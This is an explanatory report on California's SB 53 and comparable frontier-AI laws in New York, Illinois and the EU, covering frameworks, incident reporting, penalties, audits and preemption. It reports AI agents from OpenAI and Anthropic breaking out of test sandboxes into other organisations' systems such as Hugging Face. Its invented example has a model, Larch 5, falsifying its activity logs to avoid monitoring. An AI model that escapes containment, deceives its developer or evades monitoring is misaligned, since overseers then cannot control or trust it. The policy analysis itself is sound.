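The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The third of the four questions was whether a company announces a change to its commitment, and here the law requires it to do so if the change is material. But the company may weaken its framework as much as it likes, as long as the framework still covers the ten matters. The new version can also apparently be in force for almost a month before anyone outside the company sees it.

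The statute also sets no standard for the justification. If a company explained a rewrite at length but left out its most important deletion, as Anthropic did when it removed pausing from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the Attorney General might have to argue in court that explaining the other changes did not justify that one.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any generally applicable restrictions on its use. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under their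 framework.

A system card can serve as the report, so companies that already publish detailed cards may have little to add. The statute sets no minimum length or level of detail for the summaries.

Large developers must also send Cal OES, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office in writing. Developers can submit them confidentially through the portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The summaries are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so a journalist can't obtain them with a records request.

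### Which incidents the state hears about

A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. There are four categories:

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their unauthorised modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
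4. A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The developer must still report the incident to Cal OES within the 15 days.

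Only the fourth category can apply before anyone is harmed. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category, even though it could no longer control who used the model or for what.

The exception for evaluations appears only in the fourth category and covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer, whereas OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when they broke into Hugging Face. A Cal OES official nevertheless told legislators that the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exception more broadly, saying the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

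Members of the public can report incidents too. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. It can pass developers' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The public gets only an annual report of anonymised and aggregated information, starting in 2027.

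### Lying, redacting and paying

SB 53 prohibits every frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are implementing and complying with their framework. Neither ban applies if the company made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. An honest belief would therefore not protect a company that had no reasonable basis for it.

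These bans extend beyond the documents the law requires and could cover a blog post, an interview or a voluntary policy. Suppose a company announces that outside experts tested whether its new model could help with biological weapons, when they had tested only an earlier version. The announcement could violate SB 53 even if the company's framework never promised outside testing.

Companies may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The statute does not provide for routine checks on whether redactions were necessary.

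A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. The violations are:

- failing to publish or submit a compliant document;
- making a prohibited statement;
- failing to report an incident;
- failing to comply with its own framework.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a customer who spots a violation has to persuade the state to act.

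The maximum penalty is only 0.2% of the $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer. Repeated violations could cost more, but the statute doesn't specify how to count them. If a company skips a promised safety test and deploys the model to a million people, that could count as one violation or several. The penalty clause also applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must still publish transparency reports, report incidents and tell the truth, but they face no fine under that clause if they don't.

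### One model release under SB 53

Suppose the company behind Larch 4, the invented model from the earlier change log example, had revenue of $2 billion in 2026. It is therefore a large frontier developer in 2027, when it builds Larch 5. All events and dates below are invented.

| Date in 2027 | What the company does or finds | What SB 53 requires | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Starts training Larch 5, which will use 3 × 10²⁶ operations | No announcement, but the framework must cover the model | Public can read the framework |
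| 1 March | Reaches the anniversary of its last framework review | A review, with an update if appropriate | Public sees the text only if it changes |
| 20 April | Lets its engineers use Larch 5 to write code | Compliance with whatever the framework says about reviewing extensive internal use | Company only |
| 30 June | Completes a quarterly assessment of risks from internal use | A summary to Cal OES | Cal OES |
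| 6 July | Shortens the outside testing period in its framework from six weeks to two | The new text and a justification by 5 August | Public, once published |
| 20 July | Releases Larch 5 | A transparency report the same day or earlier | Public |
| 14 September | Finds that Larch 5 falsified its activity logs during ordinary work to avoid monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | An incident report by 29 September | Cal OES, and any officials to whom the state forwards it |
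| 11 October | Trains Larch 5 further and releases the new version | A new transparency report if the version is "substantially modified" | Public, if a report is due |

If the falsified logs had also pointed to an imminent risk of death, the company would have had until 15 September to alert an appropriate authority. Its customers might learn of the incident only as part of an anonymous total in a later Cal OES report.

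In July, the company could release Larch 5 after two weeks of outside testing while the public still thought its framework required six. Its transparency report would have to summarise how third parties were involved, but the company would have until 5 August to publish the new rule. In October, the company would use criteria from its own framework to decide whether it had modified the model enough to need another report.

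### Holding companies to their own text

SB 53 lets each company write its own standard and makes failure to follow it unlawful. The Legislature did not set a minimum period for outside testing or specify results that would block a release. *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that the bill requires developers to describe "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, without prescribing particular standards.

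This choice matters when two companies make different promises but do the same thing. Suppose one company's framework promises that an outside laboratory will spend at least 20 days before release testing whether each model can help with biological weapons, while another's says the company will consider outside testing where appropriate. If both release a model without any outside tests, the first has violated SB 53 and the second probably hasn't.

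There are good arguments for letting companies write the standard. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure is better than technical mandates or approval before deployment because it leaves room to experiment and lets the state base rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Anthropic's experience gives this argument some support. If the state had written the company's quick tests of biological knowledge into law, developers might still be running those tests after models had outgrown them.

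The other main argument is that disclosure generates evidence for later rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who make this argument, do not think SB 53 is enough. They say California must still decide how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort through information about incidents, and must ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents. The level of detail matters a great deal for this argument, because if one company publishes its test results and another publishes only a paragraph of reassurance, legislators will learn about the first company but very little about the industry.

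The strongest argument against the design is that it gives companies a reason to promise little, since they can avoid almost all the legal risk of a precise promise by making it vague. SB 53 could be counterproductive if companies, on their lawyers' advice, replaced the specific commitments they used to publish with general ones.

Companies have reasons to avoid publishing an empty framework, though none of them involves a fine. Scorecard reviewers can mark it down, business customers may ask for more, and a company that weakens its framework has to publish a justification.

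The wording of a commitment could matter a lot to an enforcer, as two versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy show. To prove a breach of the pause commitment in version 2.2, an enforcer would have to show what the model could do, what security Anthropic had, and that training had continued.

Under version 3.0, an enforcer might instead have to prove that Anthropic had a clear lead and lacked a strong safety case, and Anthropic could reasonably dispute both. Other commitments in version 3.0 are easy to check, such as publishing regular Risk Reports on time.

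The comparison is only an illustration, because Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with SB 53. Departing from the Responsible Scaling Policy would not in itself breach that document, although a materially false statement in the policy about catastrophic risk could still violate the law. Other companies could use the same arrangement to make ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and more cautious ones in the document that the Attorney General can enforce.

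If a company's SB 53 framework includes a clause like OpenAI's on adjusting to competitors, the company could lower its safeguards when it meets the clause's conditions and still be following the framework.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves the state to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions to discover breaches. It also quotes Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough".

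### The audits that California dropped

California came close to requiring outside checks twice. The Legislature passed the first attempt, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in 2024. According to the committee's September analysis, the bill would have required developers to prepare safety protocols before training a frontier model, to be able to shut the model down completely, and to hire third-party auditors. It would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and created a state board to issue guidance and set auditing standards.

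Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic functions, and did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also warned that focusing only on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also focuses on the largest models and adds a revenue threshold. It differs from SB 1047 mainly in how much it requires of developers.

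Wiener's second bill initially dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On 9 July 2025 he announced amendments that would make it a transparency law (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a 16 July hearing, proposed amendments to require annual third-party audits. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow.

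The audits did not survive, and several other provisions became narrower too.

| Subject | Earlier versions in 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Published on the company's website | Confidential summaries for Cal OES |
| Unauthorised access to model weights | Reportable whether or not anyone was hurt | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury |
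| Loss of control | Reportable if it caused death, injury or property damage | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Power to update who must comply | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |

Not all the changes favoured the companies. The final text broadened the definition of catastrophic risk by lowering the threshold for death or serious injury from more than 100 people to more than 50. But it also narrowed the definition by requiring a single incident, whereas the original also covered harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct".

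The committee said the narrowing was meant to address opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed it to lobbying by the technology industry. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed the bill, and other business groups wanted amendments. Anthropic supported the bill.

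The 2030 audits would have helped verify whether each developer followed its own protocol, because an independent auditor would have checked. Developers would still have had an incentive to promise little, since an auditor checking a company against a vague protocol could only have confirmed that the company complied with it.

### Decisions the law leaves alone

SB 53 reaches some part of six of the seven kinds of company decision, but usually only where the decision affects catastrophic risk.

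| Company decision | What SB 53 reaches | What stays with the company |
|---|---|---|
| Customers and access | Intended uses and generally applicable restrictions on a frontier model | Whom it serves, which customers get exceptions, whom it bans and whether they can appeal |
| User data | Nothing directly | Whether it trains on chats, how long it stores them and with whom it shares them |
| Model changes and withdrawals | A transparency report for a substantially modified model | Smaller changes, and the notice it gives before retiring a model |
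| Internal use of unreleased models | The framework's approach to catastrophic risk, and confidential summaries | What work it gives the models, and what it tells the public about them |
| Incident disclosure | The four categories of critical safety incident | Disclosure of break-ins without injury, misuse and declines in quality, unless another law applies |
| Pausing | How it uses risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model | Whether any result would make it pause |
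| Corporate governance | Internal practices for carrying out the framework | Who sits on the board, and who can rewrite or overrule the framework |

SB 53 leaves out more about customers than the table may suggest. A transparency report has to include restrictions that apply generally, so it would not show that a developer had waived one in a contract with a government agency. If SB 53 strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, the contract prevails. SB 53 also excludes lawful federal activity from catastrophic risk, so it does not cover many military uses, including some that the AI Safety Index's reviewers criticised.

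SB 53 barely addresses user data. A company could start training on every customer's conversations without changing its framework or filing a report, though privacy law and its own contracts might still restrict this. A developer could also retire a model without notice and still comply with the law.

SB 53 overrides any rule that a city or county adopts on or after 1 January 2025 about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The override doesn't cover local rules on customer terms or user data.

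## Disclosure laws in New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have passed laws modelled closely on California's SB 53. The European Union has separate rules for general-purpose models, with far larger fines. All four jurisdictions require companies to publish some documents and send others only to officials. The unpublished documents may help regulators, but customers and journalists can't learn anything from them.

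| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds | Same thresholds | All providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk |
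| What the public gets | Frontier AI framework; transparency report for each new model | The same, plus a state list of large developers | The same as New York, plus a redacted audit report from 2028 | Summary of training data |
| What only officials get | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | The same, plus contact details | The same as New York | Technical documentation, some of which also goes to firms that build on the model; notice of systemic-risk models; incident reports |
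| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits a year later | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

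### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between industry pressure and sponsors who wanted stronger rules.

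The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of SB 53, including the ten matters that a framework must address and the ban on false statements. One change of wording could discourage vague frameworks. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten matters, while the New York text requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The Attorney General could therefore at least argue that a few paragraphs of generalities do not comply.

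New York can also add to the rules without passing another law. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme, and it may consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as for information after a safety incident. If the office used this power to specify how much detail a framework needs, companies would probably publish the same text everywhere, so Californians would benefit too.

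Developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 72 hours of determining that one has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. The office must consider forwarding these reports to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue for most penalties. Large developers must also send the same quarterly summaries on internal use that California requires, but in New York they can use a different schedule only if the office agrees. New York's public records law does not cover the incident reports or the internal-use assessments.

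The Act's most unusual requirement is that a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. A privately held company has to list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more, so a developer that names a dozen investors while private might name none after going public. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

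This requirement concerns corporate governance, which SB 53 barely addresses. The office will publish the names of the companies that have filed, but not their contact details. The Act does not require the office to publish the lists of owners, but it does not specifically exempt them from records requests, so a journalist could try asking for them.

### Illinois' SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It uses the same thresholds and definitions as the other two laws. It also requires companies to make a disclosure statement like New York's and renew it every year. Companies send incident reports to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General.

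According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the disclosure statement and whistleblower protections start in Illinois on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audits on 1 January 2028. The statute gives no separate date for transparency reports, which suggests that they start in 2027 with the rest of the law. If so, for a year large developers will have to summarise risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This should cause little trouble, because California already requires one.

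Illinois wants the summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable so that outsiders can verify claims about models more easily. A program could then collect standard files from every company on the day of a release, which could save scorecard researchers a lot of work, although the summaries can still be vague.

Illinois, like New York, exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from records requests. Officials in both states must send their governor and legislature an annual report with anonymised totals, starting in January 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois.

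Both states also copied California's four categories of critical safety incident. A Cal OES official said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet California's reporting threshold. If that is correct, the break-in would not have been reportable in New York or Illinois either, and their 72-hour deadline would not have applied.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act applies to "providers", companies that develop a model and put it on the European market, regardless of their revenue. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information for the authorities or for firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training content.

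The Act places extra duties on providers of models that pose systemic risk. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses such a risk. Providers must notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also have outside experts test very capable models, monitor models after release, and report serious incidents, as Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

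Of all these documents, only the training-data summary has to be public. In its template for the summary, the Commission asks providers to list the web domains they scraped most heavily and to state whether they trained on users' interactions with their services. Because of the second item, the EU's is the only one of the four regimes to address user data directly, although California's separate training-data law, AB 2013, covers some of the same information. Users can't learn from the summary whether a company trained on a particular conversation or how long it keeps conversations.

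The Commission also supports a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, signatories give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They have to publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so a signatory can follow the Code without the public seeing either document.

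Signatories therefore vary in what they have published. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed, publish safety frameworks and system cards, but they were already doing so before the Code existed. Mistral also signed, but had published no safety framework when the Future of Life Institute graded it in 2026. The AI Office may well have received more from Mistral than the Institute's reviewers could find.

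In the three states, a large developer violates the law if it fails to comply with its own published framework. In the EU, the Commission would have to show that the company had breached the Act itself, though a broken promise might be good evidence of that.

### The size of the penalties

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes the powers the European Commission has had over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, order a company to reduce risks, and fine the company. It can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

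For a hypothetical developer with an annual worldwide turnover of $40 billion, the EU's 3% cap on fines would be $1.2 billion, or about 11 days of turnover. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, or about 13 minutes of turnover. New York would need to prove roughly 400 violations, nearly all at the higher rate for repeat offences, to reach the EU's figure.

These are maximums, and the Commission may never impose a fine close to 3%. But the difference between the maximums affects how a company's lawyers and executives think about a breach. A $1 million penalty would matter to a large developer mainly because of the publicity, while its shareholders would care about losing $1.2 billion. The Commission can also keep a model off the European market, which could cost the developer even more.

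### EU enforcement since August 2026

So far, the Commission has mostly asked companies for information. In late August it sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about safety, security and how they train their models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). It did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said some providers got no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*).

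Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that in October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and monitoring, on the advice of its panel of scientific experts. The questions followed tests in which AI agents from both companies had broken into other organisations' systems.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to these incidents, because it covers models on the market and the companies were still testing theirs. A Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during testing, but begins to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. That rule is sensible if the aim is to protect Europeans from escaped agents, but it is a broad reading of a law about products, and a company facing a large fine would have good reason to challenge it in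 court.

On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had been reporting incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing, which limits what a reporting duty can reveal.

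The AI Office was still analysing the companies' first replies in early November, and the Commission had announced no fine. Virkkunen described information requests as the usual first step, which investigations could follow, although several news outlets called the October requests an investigation. The Commission has not published the replies, so the public knows about the process mainly from what Virkkunen and her officials tell reporters.

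### One federal standard or several state laws

No US federal law imposes similar duties. For much of the past two years, the federal government has considered whether to preempt, or override, the states' laws.

The technology industry's main argument is that companies operating nationwide need consistent rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), warned that states could define AI products differently and that compliance costs would fall hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA's chief economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that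 the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

This argument is stronger for AI laws in general than for the three described here. Their main duties fall only on large developers, so they hardly burden small businesses. They are also so similar that Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes them as "essentially a national framework". New York and Illinois also let a developer satisfy some state duties by meeting an equivalent federal standard, if officials designate one. A developer must still deal with three sets of officials and two deadlines, but that is a modest burden for a large company.

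A better argument for a federal law is that the federal government could do things states would struggle to do. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary by BillTrack50. It would also require the largest developers to undergo continuing assessment by licensed outside organisations.

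Supporters of state laws mostly reply that Congress has not passed anything. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling (WTTW News, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026). States can also try different rules that Congress can learn from, as Singer, Ziosi and colleagues hope California will. For example, if New York's 72-hour deadline produced hasty, useless reports, Congress could choose a longer one.

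Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, takes a position between the two. He thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states should keep their authority over matters such as fraud and children's safety. He opposes a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His bill had a threshold and a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, like California's. It failed after the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

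OpenAI has proposed combining the two approaches. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the plan for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and preempt the states. This would preserve the existing duties but prevent a state from fixing them, for instance by adding a category of incident that covers break-ins during testing.

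### Where preemption stands

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that the administration considers too burdensome (AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026)). In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules.

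Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC can override state law on their own. The three states' laws therefore remain on the books.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which is most of what these laws do. In November one of its two lead sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, outlined a revision that would preempt only state laws less protective than the federal one and would expand incident reporting. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

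Trahan's version is more likely to be the starting point next year, because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Under it, courts would have to decide which law is more protective. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were seven days, New York's 72-hour deadline would presumably remain in force and California's 15-day deadline would not. But a state law can be stricter than the federal law on deadlines and weaker on audits, so courts would also have to decide whether to compare whole laws or single provisions.

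### The White House accord

The Trump administration has also obtained promises directly from companies. On 29 September 2026 the president and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Parts of the accord go further than SB 53, which does not require an auditor.

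But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". A signatory that never hired an auditor would face criticism but no fine, while in Illinois the same omission could cost a large developer up to $1 million from 2028. A signatory that falsely claimed to have had its catastrophic risks audited could break the law in all three states, which prohibit materially false statements about how a developer manages those risks.

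## Checking a company's account of itself

The state bans on false statements work only if someone can find out that a statement is false. If a developer's transparency report claims that the company tested a model for dangerous capabilities before employees began using it, readers can't tell from the report whether that is true. Scorecards can't settle the question, because they rely mostly on what companies publish about themselves. Shortly before Illinois adopted its law, the law firm Akerman observed that neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own safety framework.

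Auditors, outside evaluators working inside the company, and employees could all check such a claim. Each would see a different part of the evidence.

### What a compliance audit covers

A compliance audit is an independent check of whether a company did what a law or its own written policy required. The auditor reads records, interviews staff and compares dates. Testing a model means giving it tasks to find out whether it can, for example, carry out a cyberattack. A company can fail a compliance audit by skipping a step in its policy, even if its model is harmless. It can also pass with a dangerous model if the policy requires little.

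Descriptions of the Illinois law sometimes blur the difference between auditing a company's compliance and testing its models. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) refers to "safety audits of frontier AI models", which could suggest that auditors will test the models themselves. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) both describe an annual audit of developers' compliance. On that reading, a clean report would show that the company had kept to its framework but wouldn't establish that its models were safe.

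From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent third party to do the audit. The developer therefore chooses the auditor and presumably pays it. According to BillTrack50, the Act also sets requirements for access, reporting, record-keeping and publishing the results. The public will get a redacted report.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification, since the state no longer relies only on documents that developers write about themselves. Auditors will still spend much of their time reading such documents, but they should be able to compare the published ones with internal records, which customers and journalists can't do.

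### California's rules for auditors

California dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it. The state is now writing rules for auditors, but it isn't requiring developers to hire one. Governor Newsom signed two laws on the subject on 9 September 2026.

California's AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts such an audit must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency. The agency will publish each auditor's qualifications and procedures, except for trade secrets.

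The auditor gives its report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. The report must cover the audit's results, any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its own safety standards where these fall within the audit's scope. It must also describe material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. The law gives auditors no right to see anything, so a company could withhold its access logs, but the auditor would have to report the gap if it was material.

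An auditor may accept reasonable pay from the company it audits, but it may not check its own work or have other interests that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the company in the matter under audit. An earlier version of the bill would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version stops individuals from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit.

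SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, requires the same agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets an IVO charge the company it assesses market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. It also states that no company has to hire an IVO.

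Early versions of the bill gave companies a stronger reason to volunteer. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that if someone sued over an injury caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the evidence showed otherwise. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant in court but doesn't decide the case. That is better for injured people, who might otherwise lose because of a lax certificate, but it makes an audit less valuable to the company paying for it.

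| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | Not specified, but only registered auditors qualify from 2029 | The company, if it wants an assessment |
| Who pays | Presumably the developer | The company may pay reasonable compensation | The company may pay market rates, whatever the result |
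| What the auditor may see | The Act sets access requirements | No right of access, but the auditor must report material gaps | No right of access |
| What becomes public | A redacted audit report | The auditor's details and procedures, not its findings | The criteria for IVOs |

IVOs must also report every year to the agency and the Legislature on their methods, governance and funding, but they don't have to include what they found at any particular company.

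In April, Virginia enacted a bill on licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to LegiList's *HB 797* (2026). *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, nevertheless calls California's SB 813 the first framework of its kind in the nation. MLex (2026) expects other states to follow California next year. Random Lengths News reports that Newsom has ordered agencies to fast-track both California laws, and that in November the experts he convened recommended making independent testing mandatory.

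### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who visits once a year may learn about a broken promise months later. An embedded evaluator, an outside expert who works inside the company, can follow decisions as they happen.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to accepting them whatever other companies did. Sam Altman, his counterpart at OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month both companies signed the White House accord, which covers an external auditor. Hiring an auditor would not fulfil the earlier pledges, because an auditor can work entirely from outside the company and after the event.

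An evaluator "embedded" in a company might only be able to send prompts to an unreleased model, or might also be able to read test results, training plans and staff messages. Only the broader access could let the evaluator check most of the company decisions that rules for model behavior don't cover. Outsiders would need to know the terms of access to tell which kind a company had granted.

The terms on publication are just as important. If the company can veto what evaluators publish, the public may see only favorable findings. If it can end the contract at will, evaluators may hold back criticism even without a veto. A company could reduce both problems by committing to a fixed-length contract and letting evaluators state publicly whether it gave them the access it promised.

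Evaluators who find something alarming also have little legal protection. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation, even if they take part in a government investigation. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees who report that the auditor has broken the rules for auditors, which is different from reporting the company they are auditing.

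### What SB 53 offers employees

Employees often know about a broken promise before anyone else does. SB 53 protects them at two levels, building on California's general whistleblower law.

The law protects any employee who reports a legal violation to a government agency, or to someone inside the company with authority to investigate or correct it. Employees need reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, but they don't have to be right. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so breaking a promise in one is a violation that any employee can report.

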